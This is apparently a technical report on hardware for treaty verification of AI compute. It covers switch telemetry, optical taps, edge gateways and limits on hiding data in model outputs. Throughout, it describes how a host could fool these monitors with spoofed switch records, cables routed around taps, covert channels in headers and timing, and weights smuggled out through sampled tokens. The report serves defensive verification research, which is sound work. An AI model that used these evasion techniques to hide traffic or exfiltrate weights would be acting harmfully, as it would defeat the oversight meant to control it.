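Letting the verifier administer the switches would require the host to hand over control of the equipment that directs its production traffic, and a mistake or sabotage could stop the cluster. The verifier could also easily spy on the host, because a few ERSPAN commands could send whole packets of model weights or users' prompts to any collector the switch could reach. A read-only account would avoid these dangers, but the verifier would have to rely on the host's software to report its own settings accurately.

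Another possibility is attestation, in which a security chip in the switch, called a trusted platform module (TPM), records fingerprints of the software as it starts and signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier then compares the fingerprints with those of an approved version. NVIDIA's InfiniBand manual has a section on TPM attestation, but the switches it covers cannot mirror traffic. On an Ethernet switch, the attestation would also have to cover the mirror settings throughout the capture, because an administrator can change them without restarting the switch.

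Both sides would still have to trust the switch chip and the TPM. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey concluding that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their design avoids the problem by using optical splitters to let the host observe everything the monitoring equipment sends to the verifier.

A splitter on the cable from a mirror port could reassure the host in the same way, but it would not show the verifier whether the switch had left packets out. To test for omissions, the verifier could place optical taps on a few randomly chosen links and compare their recordings with the mirrored copies. This test would not work on copper links, where mirroring is most useful.

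## In-band telemetry and programmable switches

A mirrored packet shows that data passed through one switch, but not where the data came from or went next. In-band network telemetry (INT) can provide that information. Each switch writes a short record into a packet as it passes, and the last switch removes the records and reports them. A verifier could use the reports to reconstruct the packet's route through the compute fabric without receiving the data inside it. Some switches also let operators program the chip to summarize traffic, which could reduce the amount a verifier has to collect.

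### How switches record a packet's path

P4.org, an industry group, defined the format in its *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* (2020). A source, which can be a network card or the first switch, keeps a list of the traffic to monitor. When a packet matches the list, the source inserts 16 bytes of headers, which specify what each switch should measure and how many switches may add measurements. Each switch on the path then inserts its measurements in front of those from earlier switches. The sink, often the last switch before the destination server, removes the headers and measurements, delivers the original packet and can send the records to a collector.

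The switch's ID, the pair of ports the packet used, the time it spent in the switch and the length of the queue take 4 bytes each. Timestamps for arrival and departure take 8 bytes each. In a cluster with three tiers of switches, a packet may pass through five of them, so recording the four short fields adds:

5 switches × 4 fields × 4 bytes = 80 bytes

That is about 2% of a 4,096-byte packet, or 2.3% with the 16 bytes of headers. Replacing the time spent in the switch with both timestamps raises the total to 156 bytes, or 3.8%. The operator must configure the links to accept these longer packets. If a record would not fit, the switch leaves it out and sets a flag, which shows that something is missing but not which switch omitted it.

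Transfers can slow by more than these percentages. *PINT* (Ben Basat, Antichi and colleagues, 2020) simulated a network of 64 servers running at about 70% of capacity. Adding 48 bytes to each 1,500-byte packet (3.2%) made transfers take 10% longer on average, and adding 108 bytes (7.2%) made them take 25% longer. The simulated links ran at 10 Gb/s and carried web-search traffic, so the figures do not apply directly to an AI cluster. But an AI cluster's links have little room for extra bytes during the bursts of traffic in a training run.

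### Sending separate reports

INT also has a mode, once called "postcards", in which each switch sends its own report to the collector and leaves the packet unchanged. The collector then has to work out which reports describe the same packet. For RDMA traffic, it could match them by address and sequence number, if the reports include the start of the packet.

The drawback is the volume of reports. At 24 million full-size packets per second, a 100-byte report on every packet received would come to about 19 Gb/s for each busy 800 Gb/s port and about 1.2 Tb/s for a 64-port switch. The Open Networking Foundation's *In-band Network Telemetry (INT)* (2021) describes an open-source network in which every switch reports on all traffic, but operators can be more selective. The *Telemetry Report Format* (2020), a companion to the INT specification, also covers reports triggered by congestion or lost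 packets.

Asterfusion's *IPT (In-band Path Telemetry) Technology Whitepaper* describes a compromise for AI clusters. The first switch copies a sample of packets, cuts off most of each copy's contents and sends the copies along the same path as the originals. Every switch adds about 14 bytes to each copy, and the last one forwards it to the collector. The original packets stay the same length, but the copies take up some bandwidth.

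### Detecting detours

The most useful part of these records for a verifier is the sequence of switches and ports, which it can compare with the host's declared cabling plan. A packet that leaves through a supposedly unused port may be going to undeclared servers. The records could also show data passing between two groups of servers that the host has declared separate, or traffic avoiding the links where the verifier has installed taps. Port totals are weaker evidence than these records of which servers are communicating.

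INT can help reveal a device that adds no record. Each router lowers the time to live, a number in the packet's IP header, by one. Each switch that adds an INT record also lowers INT's remaining hop count by one. If the time to live has fallen by six and the remaining hop count by five, the packet has passed through a router that added no record. This check would miss a device that forwards packets without lowering the time to live.

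Timestamps could reveal some of those devices, since a detour takes time. Light needs about a microsecond to travel 200 meters through fiber, so clocks accurate to a microsecond could expose a detour to a distant building but probably not one to the next rack. An extra switch is also hard to notice because it slows traffic so little. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026) gives a delay of less than 250 nanoseconds for Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra.

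INT can also change the path it measures. One version for RoCE traffic marks packets by replacing their port number, which switches commonly use to choose among equally good paths, so marked packets are likely to take a different route from unmarked ones. Operators can avoid this by marking packets in another field. Even then, one packet's record is weak evidence of the next packet's path, because the network cards and switches that Khashab and colleagues describe rebalance traffic within microseconds. A verifier would therefore have to sample many packets from each transfer.

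INT records omit the contents of a transfer. Some reports include the first part of the packet, which identifies the sender and receiver, but a declared and an undeclared training run on the same servers could produce almost identical paths. The verifier would also have no fingerprint to compare with the host's stored data.

### Shorter records

PINT, a system by Ben Basat and colleagues, adds much less to each packet. The first switch adds a fixed-size field, later switches can change its contents, and the last switch removes it. Each packet therefore carries only part of the information, and a server combines the parts from many packets. With 16 bits per packet, PINT could trace paths, estimate delays and support congestion control at the same time, with performance comparable to existing methods. However, its path tracing assumes that all the packets in a transfer take the same route.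 In a cluster that spreads packets over many routes, the server could combine pieces of different paths.

Congestion signaling (CSIG), which Google uses in production, records even less about the path. Each packet carries a 4- or 8-byte tag with one measurement, such as available bandwidth. A switch overwrites the tag only if its own value is worse. *CSIG Telemetry At Layer 2* (Bottorff, Karp and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five switches have 100, 95, 70, 90 and 20 Gb/s available. The packet arrives with the value 20 and an indication of where the bottleneck was, so a verifier would not learn the values at the other four switches.

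| Format | Bytes added per packet | Share of 4,096 bytes | Information recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT, four short fields, five switches | 96 | 2.3% | Every switch, with ports, delay and queue length |
| INT, separate reports | 0 | 0% | The same, in a report from each switch |
| PINT | 2 | 0.05% | Path, congestion and delay, spread over many packets |
| CSIG | 4 or 8 | 0.1–0.2% | One measurement from the worst point on the path |

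CSIG can still reveal something about training. Bottorff and colleagues map the available bandwidth between each pair of areas in the cluster for one of Google's production training jobs. A verifier might compare such a map with a job's declared layout. Congested areas would stand out, but a slow undeclared transfer over an otherwise quiet link might not.

### What a programmable switch can compute

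Most switch chips have fixed functions that an operator can configure but not rewrite. In a programmable switch, the operator can write some of the packet-processing steps in a language called P4. As *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025) explains, a parser first picks out fields from each packet's headers. The fields then pass through a series of match-action stages. Each stage looks up values in a table and performs a simple action, such as changing a field, adding to a counter or choosing an output port. A deparser then reassembles the packet.

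A packet normally goes through this pipeline once. *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (2024) notes that even in Intel's Tofino, the best-known programmable switch chip, the operator can configure but not program the traffic manager between the incoming and outgoing pipelines.

Speed is the main constraint. A switch with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s may have to handle 1.5 billion full-size packets per second, so each stage has time for only a few simple operations, such as comparing, adding or hashing header fields. A stage cannot run an open-ended loop or easily examine a whole packet. Programmers can send a packet through repeatedly, each time cutting off the part already examined, but this uses capacity. If each pass handled 128 bytes, fingerprinting 4,096 bytes of data would take 32 passes.

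Memory is also scarce, typically tens of megabytes for all the tables and counters, but that is enough for some useful records. For example, a verifier might want an 8-byte count of the data sent between every pair of network cards in a cluster of 576 servers with eight cards each. A complete table for all 4,608 cards would take 170 MB, but a leaf switch connected to 32 of them needs to count only what those 32 send, which takes about 1.2 MB. When exact counts do not fit, a switch can use sketches, which take less memory but allow some error.

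Such measurements can run continuously. *The Power of Indirection* (2026) describes a prototype with eight servers, each connected at 100 Gb/s, in which Tofino switches collected traffic statistics while forwarding packets. Every 500 microseconds, a controller used the statistics to change how traffic was divided between two switching chips. The eight connections together had only the capacity of one 800 Gb/s link, so the prototype is weak evidence about a full-size cluster.

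Recognizing a type of workload is more demanding than counting bytes. *FENIX* (2025) pairs a Tofino 2 switch with a separate reconfigurable chip that classifies traffic with a neural network. Broadcom has built a neural network into the switch chip itself, in the Trident 5-X12. According to Signal Integrity Journal's *Broadcom Introduces Industry's First Switch with On-Chip Neural Network*, the network can look for patterns across the whole chip, such as many transfers arriving at one port at once, which is common in AI workloads. Operators can train it on their own traffic, according to Gazettabyte's *Broadcom's taps AI to improve switch chip traffic analysis*. A treaty verifier would need to check that training, because a host could train the network to classify prohibited traffic as normal.

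### Available hardware in 2026

Intel stopped developing its Tofino switch chips in January 2023 but at first kept selling existing models. A discontinuation notice from Intel (2024) set October 30, 2024 as the last date for orders and February 28, 2025 as the last date for shipments. The fastest Tofino in the notice handles 12.8 Tb/s, an eighth of the capacity of the newest AI switches. Researchers still use Tofino for prototypes, but a verifier could not plan to buy it for a new treaty system. *FENIX* names Broadcom's Trident and Juniper's Trio as programmable alternatives.

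The largest AI switches use other chips. Broadcom's 102.4 Tb/s Tomahawk 6 is in volume production, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch*. insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025) lists telemetry and congestion signaling among its features. In February 2026, Cisco announced the G300, a competing chip with the same capacity. IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026) describes its telemetry as a way to improve performance and respond quickly to failures. The telemetry on these chips does not necessarily record every packet's path.

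For its Spectrum-X Ethernet clusters, NVIDIA combines readings from switches, network cards and servers. The cards report how many packets they have marked for flexible routing, and the switches report the routes they selected. NVIDIA expects RoCE traffic in a healthy cluster to spread evenly over the links between leaf and spine switches, and it attributes any imbalance to differences in how engineers configured the leaf switches. A verifier could investigate an imbalance, but it would not prove an undeclared transfer. Juniper's *Understanding Inband Telemetry* documents INT itself, including the mode with separate reports.

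Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI networks, does not guarantee detailed path records either. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that version 1.0 required little of switches beyond spreading traffic over equal paths and marking packets during congestion. Version 1.1 extends the standard to scale-up networks (Kerner, *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks*, October 2026), and Vaidya lists CSIG as part of that version. CSIG does not need the newest hardware, since Ravi, Karp and colleagues tested it on five generations of switches (*CSIG*, 2026).

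Operators have little commercial reason to pay for more detailed telemetry. Dukkipati, Ratnasamy and Shenker found that congestion control using sophisticated in-network telemetry typically performed within 3% of congestion control using signals that servers can measure themselves. States that want complete path records might therefore have to specify them in procurement or in the agreement itself.

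InfiniBand does not appear to have a public equivalent of INT. P4.org's detailed header formats are for IP traffic, which includes RoCE but not native InfiniBand. On an InfiniBand network, software called the subnet manager sets the forwarding tables, and engineers can use those tables to work out the route between two ports. This gives the expected route rather than a record of the path a packet took, and it is less conclusive if switches can choose among several routes.

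### Telemetry from the host's own switches

The *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* defines the source, the sink and every switch between them as "a trusted entity", and assumes that one organization administers them all. This suits an operator looking for faults, but in a treaty that organization would be the host, the party being verified.

The host would choose which traffic to monitor, so it could leave out an undeclared job. It also assigns the switch IDs and could give an undeclared switch the ID of a declared one. INT's standard fields contain no signature, so a later switch could rewrite the earlier records before the sink reported them. Data may also be missing for legitimate reasons, because the specification lets a switch fill in a placeholder when a value is unavailable and sometimes lets it add no record.

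Optical taps on a few randomly chosen links could help expose false records, just as they could expose missing mirrored copies. On a cable between a leaf switch and a spine switch, every monitored packet heading to the spine should contain an entry from that leaf switch, and the same entry should later appear in the sink's report. If the host does not know which cables the verifier is checking, it would have to keep the records consistent on all of them. The taps would not expose traffic that the host had left off the monitoring list unless the verifier also demanded an explanation for every unmarked packet on the tapped cable.

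The verifier could instead put its own programmable switch behind the taps to count and classify the diverted traffic. The host could not reprogram that switch but would want to inspect it. The taps would still have to cover the right cables, and the switch would have to keep up with the traffic. A 12.8 Tb/s Tofino could receive both directions of at most eight fully loaded 800 Gb/s links.

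## The case for passive optical taps inside the cluster

For a verifier, the main advantage of a passive optical tap is that it copies the signal on the cable without using the host's switches or network cards. Counters, mirrored packets and telemetry, by contrast, all come from equipment that the host configures.

### How a splitter copies light

The two common kinds of splitter are fused and planar. To make a fused splitter, a manufacturer heats two bare fibers until they join, then stretches the joint. Mylinking, a vendor of network taps, explains that some of the light in one fiber leaks into the other where the joint is narrow. The temperature, tension and joint length during manufacture determine how much light crosses over, so nobody can change the split ratio later with a command. A planar splitter divides the light on a small glass chip, in a channel that branches in two.

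A 90/10 splitter sends 90% of the light to the original receiver and 10% to the monitor, which works only if the link can tolerate that loss. Each direction of a link needs its own splitter, as *Challenges in the capture and dissemination of measurements from high-speed networks* (2013) illustrates.

A splitter has no power supply, processor or software, so nobody can hack it remotely, and it keeps working if the monitoring equipment fails. NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP*, a range of taps for links of up to 400 Gb/s, has no network address and copies damaged frames along with intact ones. A passive copy also preserves the original timing and the error-correction data, both of which port mirroring loses, but the recorder then has to align the lanes and correct errors itself.

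The simplicity also helps the host. A splitter can't delay or rewrite traffic, which Cankaya notes addresses the fear that a verifier might plant a backdoor in a model by tampering with a training run. A laser hidden in the monitoring equipment could send light back into the splitter, but most of it would travel toward the transmitter, away from the receiver. The host could also insist on a recorder with no laser on the side facing the splitter.

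The host can also put a splitter on the recorder's output, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, and check each fingerprint against the original data. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya tries to limit the parts that both sides must trust to simple analog components such as splitters, with each side trusting only its own processors.

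### Sampling links at random

Cankaya's research note of April 2026 applies these splitters to the traffic between scalable units. The example unit has 256 GPUs, and Cankaya assumes eight spine switches for traffic to other units, each with 64 ports at 400 Gb/s:

8 switches × 64 ports × 400 Gb/s = 204.8 Tb/s

Half of the 512 ports connect to the unit's own leaf switches and the other half lead out of the unit, which leaves 256 links to tap. Counting both directions, their combined capacity is also 204.8 Tb/s.

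Nobody could afford to store that much traffic. Tapping only some of the links would be cheaper, but the host could send undeclared traffic over the others. Cankaya therefore proposes putting splitters on all 256 links and recording only a small, random part of the traffic. The splitters' monitor branches lead to an optical switch, which connects one branch at a time to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA timestamps and fingerprints the data.

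Unlike with port mirroring, the host's administrators can't look up which link the verifier is recording. The design also needs less electronics, because no chip has to read the other 255 links.

Cankaya suggests recording about 0.01% of the traffic, or 20 Gb/s. A large training run repeats similar exchanges for months, so even a small sample has a good chance of including some of them. Each sample can also reveal a lot, because a set of gradients depends on all the training examples in one or more batches. When a model is answering users, a piece of its key-value cache (the intermediate results it keeps for text it has already processed) can reflect tens of thousands of tokens. If the host has declared the job truthfully, the verifier can rerun part of it from a checkpoint and compare the results with the sample.

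The comparison is harder if the recorder keeps only a fingerprint. The host can't store all its compute traffic either, so it would have to regenerate the data behind any fingerprint the verifier challenged, and even a tiny rounding difference would change the fingerprint. Cankaya suggests that the recorder could store the sampled data instead of a fingerprint, or that the host could log details such as the batch size at each moment, to reproduce the calculation bit for bit later. Storing the data would put pieces of the host's models inside the recorder, which would then need the same protection as the rest of the cluster. Cankaya considers the logging option more speculative.

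Baker and colleagues would also log random samples, but with taps at the level of individual servers or higher. Taps on each server's links could catch a job running on a few servers within one unit, which Cankaya's example would miss. However, they would require more hardware, and Baker and colleagues list designing suitable taps, or finding existing ones, as an open problem. If each tap selected its sample electronically, it would need a receiver fast enough for the whole link. Cankaya's optical switch selects the sample before the signal reaches any electronics, so many links can share one recorder.

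Cankaya also considers tapping lower in the network and estimates that tapping the optical levels of the compute fabric would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the price of the data center, depending on the level. Much of the difference comes from multimode fiber, which is common inside units and poorly suited to splitters. Switching one level to single-mode fiber would add about 0.1% if the operator ordered it with the cluster, or about 1% as a retrofit.

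### The cost of the sampler

Cankaya puts the sampler for one unit at about $25,000. The optical switch accounts for $10,000 to $15,000 of this, an estimate based on a retail price of about $5,000 for a model with 64 inputs. The FPGA costs $5,000, and splices and other parts make up the rest. The unit costs about $12 million, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that xAI spent $9.3 billion on the buildings and 200,000 GPUs of its Colossus 1 site. The sampler would add about 0.2% to the cost of the unit.

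One link out of 256 carries 0.4% of the capacity, about 40 times the intended sampling rate of 0.01%, so the recorder would have to be idle more than 97% of the time. It could easily do this by, for example, taking two or three 10-millisecond samples each second, and would then return to any given link about every 100 seconds on average.

The number of fibers is a bigger problem. A switch with 256 inputs and one output selects a single fiber, but an FR4 link has two and a DR4 link has eight. On a DR4 link, that fiber would carry only one of the four lanes in one direction, which is probably too little to decode. Cankaya lists this striping of data across lanes among the unresolved questions.

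One solution is to use several optical switches that always select fibers from the same link. To record both directions, a unit with FR4 links would need two switches, and a unit with DR4 links would need eight.

Splitters may also cost more than Cankaya assumes. Cankaya treats their cost as trivial, but the retailer LightOptics sells a *4-Link LC Fiber TAP Singlemode 10G/40G/100G/400G passive network TAP FHD5 Module* for $188.90. The module covers four two-fiber links, so it costs about $24 per fiber. The estimates below combine that price with Cankaya's prices for the other parts.

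| Cost per 256-GPU unit | FR4 links (2 fibers) | DR4 links (8 fibers) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters | 512, about $12,000 | 2,048, about $48,000 |
| Optical switches | 2, $20,000–30,000 | 8, $80,000–120,000 |
| FPGA and other parts | About $10,000 | About $10,000 |
| Total | $42,000–52,000 | $138,000–178,000 |
| Share of the unit's cost | 0.4% | 1.2–1.5% |

Buying in bulk would lower these figures. If every unit had taps, a verifier could also halve the number of splitters and switches by tapping only outgoing fibers, because every transfer between units leaves one of them. Even the higher total is well below 5%, the most Cankaya thinks a verification system should cost, but it is above the preferred target of 1%. The figures exclude the physical security needed to stop the host from running a cable around the taps.

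### Fingerprinting all storage traffic

Cankaya proposes fingerprinting everything sent over the storage fabric. Keeping complete copies would take at least as much storage as the data center already has, but fingerprints and timestamps are small. The host would hold the original data at least until the verifier's trusted equipment had checked it.

The example unit has 128 storage ports at 200 Gb/s, or 25.6 Tb/s, but storage traffic comes in bursts. Documentation for 3FS, the file system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shows peaks of about 40 GB/s and an average of about 3 GB/s. From this, Cankaya estimates that storage links run at about 6% of their capacity on average. The plan allows for twice that average, or about 3 Tb/s per unit. Every link has a receiver, and the receivers share a smaller number of FPGAs.

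The FPGAs would fall behind if too many links were busy at the same time, so the host would have to stagger large transfers. Cankaya considers this a minor constraint that the taps could check. Servers saving a checkpoint can first copy it into their own memory, then send it to storage gradually while training continues. Restarting after a crash is less convenient because many servers need to read the checkpoint immediately. But at 3 Tb/s, a unit could read 5.4 TB, Lucid's estimate of the memory needed to train DeepSeek-R1, in about 14 seconds.

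For each unit, three to six FPGAs would cost $15,000 to $30,000, and 64 receivers at 400 Gb/s would cost $20,000 to $30,000. Together they would add 0.3% to 0.5% to the unit's price. If none of the storage links use single-mode fiber, replacing the modules on one set of links would add nearly $40,000 and raise the total to between 0.6% and 0.8%.

The count of 64 receivers looks low because, at 400 Gb/s each, they can take in 25.6 Tb/s, the capacity of the storage ports in only one direction. Dataset reads and checkpoint writes travel in opposite directions, so covering both would apparently take 128 receivers and cost another $20,000 to $30,000.

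The two sides also have to agree on what to fingerprint. Operators don't normally keep packet headers, so a host that saved only the file could not reproduce the fingerprint of a whole packet. The recorder could fingerprint just the contents, or someone could store the headers, which Cankaya estimates would triple the verifier's storage needs. Amodo Design found that removing the headers barely affects a recorder's speed, but it considers how to define the fingerprinted data consistently to be the most important open question.

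### Supplying taps worldwide

Cankaya also estimates how many parts a global treaty would require, starting from Epoch AI's figure of 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide (a measure of computing power based on NVIDIA's H100 GPU). That equals about 58,600 of the example units. Epoch AI expected the stock to reach about 100 million H100 equivalents by 2027. Cankaya's published totals are meant to describe the 15 million stock but match the 100 million one, so the table gives totals for both, recalculated from the number of parts per unit, with storage and compute taps added together.

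| Part | Per unit | 15 million H100 equivalents | 100 million H100 equivalents | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters | 320 | 19 million | 125 million | About 200 million for China Mobile alone in 2025–27 |
| Optical switches | 1 | 59,000 | 390,000 | 10,000 in 2023; over 50,000 forecast for 2029 |
| FPGAs | 4–7 | 230,000–410,000 | 1.6–2.7 million | Probably low millions a year |
| Single-mode modules, if all need replacing | 640 | 38 million | 250 million | Over 20 million 400 and 800 Gb/s modules in 2024; 71 million 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s modules forecast for 2026 |

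Cankaya identifies optical switches and single-mode modules as the main bottlenecks, since manufacturers already struggle to meet demand for both. The module shortage should ease as more new clusters are built with single-mode fiber, because those links need no replacement modules.

The shortage of optical switches could be worse than the table suggests. At eight switches per unit for DR4 links, today's stock would need about 470,000, which is more than nine years of production at the rate forecast for 2029. But the forecasts probably describe switches that connect many inputs to many outputs. A sampler needs only one output, so manufacturers might make suitable models more quickly. Cankaya also thinks low demand limits production more than manufacturing difficulty does.

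An agreement that began with the largest sites would need far fewer parts. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 units, so it would need about 780 optical switches under Cankaya's design, which uses one per unit, or about 6,250 at eight per unit. For a worldwide rollout, Cankaya expects storage taps to take between several months and a year, and compute taps to take several years unless governments treated the work as urgent.

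### Prototypes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean built a prototype with physical taps in 2025 and that Amodo Design built one in 2026, but they do not give the prototypes' link speeds or results.

Amodo has published tests of the recorder that would sit behind a tap, but reports no splitter or optical switch in the setup. A second server generated traffic at up to 400 Gb/s, and software on a 32-core server fingerprinted the packets as they arrived. The fastest algorithms kept up with 4,096-byte packets using only 16 processing threads, but none kept up with 64-byte packets. These results are encouraging for AI clusters, which mostly send large packets. Amodo considers a server on every link impractical for a cluster with more than 10,000 links, and expects some verification schemes to need FPGAs or custom chips. It has not yet tested an FPGA version.

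Installing the taps and proving that they cover the right cables may take longer than building the recorder. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress review in which Amodo rated assurance of tap installation, physical security and audits as "not on track". Cankaya recommends starting with a small demonstration on a cluster that only runs finished models, using parts already on the market. Such a cluster would be a fairly easy first test because it sends little traffic between units.

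## The case for capturing only what crosses the edge of the site

Taps on the compute fabric can record only a sample of its traffic. The links between the site and the outside world carry far less traffic, so a verifier could capture all of it. Because a hidden job is normally of little use unless instructions can get in and results can get out, capturing all traffic at the edge could constrain hidden jobs without attaching anything to the compute fabric.

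### Accounting for everything that leaves

In the April 2026 research note, Cankaya proposes that the recorded inputs and the declared work must together explain everything that leaves the site. This test is stricter than looking for suspicious traffic, which would not be enough because a host could disguise undeclared results as ordinary answers to users. The verifier picks a random sample of the outgoing data, and a secure facility recomputes it from the prompts and the declared model. The same test applies to administrators' sessions and status reports, as far as they follow predictably from the inputs.

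Some values, such as a GPU's temperature or the exact time of an event, cannot be recomputed, so a host could hide information in them. How much it could hide depends on how much freedom each report allows and how many reports it sends. The parties could limit this by agreeing on fixed formats, rounded figures and fewer reports.

This test does little to control incoming traffic. Users can type anything, so Cankaya and colleagues set no limit on instructions hidden in prompts. They suggest a device could reword prompts while preserving their meaning, but this might make the model's answers worse. In practice, the case for edge capture depends on controlling outgoing traffic.

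Cankaya's example of a serious violation is secretly exporting 0.1% of the output of a cluster whose 100,000 GPUs produce 100 million tokens per second. At 16 to 32 bits per token, this would take 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s. To rule this out, an edge system would have to keep the hidden capacity below that rate.

### How much traffic crosses the edge

Cankaya estimates edge traffic from figures that DeepSeek published about its own service. DeepSeek uses some servers to process prompts and others to generate answers, and each server generating answers produces about 14,800 tokens per second. With a similar split, 26 of the 32 servers in a unit would generate answers:

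26 servers × 14,800 tokens/s ≈ 385,000 tokens/s

385,000 tokens/s × 250 bytes = 96 MB/s ≈ 0.77 Gb/s

Most of the 250 bytes is packaging. Chat services often stream an answer one token at a time, and each token travels in a message that contains labels such as the model's name. OpenAI's format uses 228 characters to deliver the word "Hello". Prompts arrive in one piece and add only about 1.8 MB/s.

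A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 of these units, so its edge traffic totals about 600 Gb/s, which a single 800 Gb/s link could carry.

Cankaya describes this as the minimum traffic for a site running at full capacity and allows for 100 times as much, or 60 Tb/s. Capturing that would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical modules at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. That total, which again excludes physical security, is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1.

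The low cost depends on edge traffic staying within that hundredfold margin. In the later working paper, Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic at a data center's edge as an open question. NVIDIA recommends at least two 100 Gb/s outside links for its 576-server design. As a rough check, two such links could carry about 14 times the 14 Gb/s that Cankaya's method gives for a cluster of that size.

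The estimate also assumes that the cluster is serving a language model. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. But packaging already makes streamed text about 60 times larger, so switching to images would probably raise edge traffic only about fivefold. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 across several sites, with gradients exchanged every ten seconds, would add about 1 Tb/s in each direction, which is more than all the text but still within the margin.

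### A gateway that rewrites traffic

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture this traffic. The gateway receives each packet, removes features that could hide a message and sends the packet on, because a passive splitter at the edge would let hidden messages reach their destination. Security researchers call this kind of gateway an active warden. Earlier active wardens were designed for a single party that owned and trusted the device.

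The gateway could sit just inside the point where the site decrypts users' traffic, so it handles readable data. If the host also encrypts traffic within the site, the gateway would fingerprint the encrypted data and the host would keep the keys for later checks. A large site would probably need many gateways, perhaps one for each pod.

The gateway first rewrites header fields that the sender can normally choose, such as some port numbers and a connection's starting sequence number. It can set unused padding to zero, but other fields need random numbers, because an attacker who guessed their values might take over a connection. Neither side can control how these numbers are chosen, since it could use them to send messages.

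The two sides therefore generate the numbers together, using what cryptographers call a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Both devices then reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. With four-bit numbers, for example:

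1010 XOR 0110 = 1100

The result is unpredictable if either side chose its number at random, and the commitments stop one side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets do not have to wait for new ones. The gateway uses them in strict order, so both sides know which value each packet should contain. The gateway also keeps a table of the original values, at about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies reach the right program.

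Next, the gateway holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that a sender can't hide a message in the gaps between them. Retransmitting the data also removes any message hidden in the physical properties of the original light. In one example, Cankaya and colleagues use a 10-millisecond delay. That would badly slow GPUs exchanging gradients, but users would hardly notice it, since a language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

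A hash processor also fingerprints the contents of the packets, leaving out the headers, and the gateway sends the verifier only these fingerprints. The parties have to agree in advance how many packets each fingerprint covers. The gateway does not send timestamps, because even a timestamp could contain a hidden message. Each side instead records when a fingerprint arrives.

### How each side checks the other's devices

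The verifier relies on the hash processor to produce correct fingerprints, but the host has reason to fear that the processor will also send out prompts or model weights. As with the recorders behind passive taps, Cankaya and colleagues put a splitter on the processor's output so that the host can check every fingerprint.

A correct fingerprint could still convey a message through its timing. The host therefore controls a second device, which receives the fingerprints and retransmits them on its own schedule. Because this device could alter the fingerprints, another splitter sends a copy of the final output back to the verifier's hash processor, which compares it with the fingerprints it sent.

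Splitters also let both sides compare the rewritten headers with the random numbers they generated together. The host can place splitters before and after the gateway to confirm that the gateway has not changed any packet's contents.

With these checks, neither side has to trust the other's processors. Both rely only on the splitters and one-way optical parts, which contain no circuits. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to replace, so that inspectors could take any of them to a laboratory without notice. By contrast, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

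When a check fails, the parties have to determine whether someone cheated or a component malfunctioned. The verifier could even make its device fail on purpose, since each deliberate error could reveal one bit of information. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a limit for errors and investigate if it is exceeded. How the devices could securely raise an alarm when they disagree is an open question.

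### From simulation to hardware

Cankaya and colleagues have not tested the gateway in hardware. Their Python simulation processed about 39 Mb/s, and a 200,000-GPU site would need about 15,000 times that speed even without the hundredfold margin. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months for a demonstration with a single AI server, an FPGA-based gateway and a server to check the results.

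The speed looks achievable. Researchers at Rice University built a warden for high-speed links by reprogramming a Tofino switch, and a single server in Google's network has handled 37 Gb/s in software. At that rate, 17 servers could process 600 Gb/s. But neither system had to satisfy two parties that distrust each other. For a treaty, Cankaya would prefer a purpose-made FPGA with the warden's logic built into its circuits, which nobody has made yet.

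The gateway also has to be very reliable because, unlike a passive splitter, it cuts the link if it fails. At Cankaya's assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the 385,000 tokens per second from one unit are worth about $67,000 a day. Losing all outside connections would cost a 200,000-GPU site about $2 million an hour, so the host would probably want spare gateways.

The design depends on physical control of the site, however well the gateway is engineered. The host can send results unobserved through any exit that lacks a gateway. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is guarding the site and leave the methods for guarding it to other work.

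### Information hidden in model outputs

The gateway can clean up headers and timing, but it can't freely rewrite a model's answers. Those answers have by far the most remaining room for hidden data, because the verifier can't always recompute them exactly. A language model usually picks each token partly at random. If the verifier has the random seed, recomputing an answer should reproduce it, but tiny rounding differences occasionally change a token. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a host could hide deliberate changes among them.

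Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much room this leaves. For one model with 30 billion parameters, their checks cut the information that a host could hide to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. That model chooses from about 152,000 possible tokens, so each token can convey at most about 17 bits. Cankaya and colleagues apply the result to a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

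0.5% × 17 bits ≈ 0.1 bits per token

200,000 × 2,000 tokens/s × 0.1 bits = 40 Mb/s

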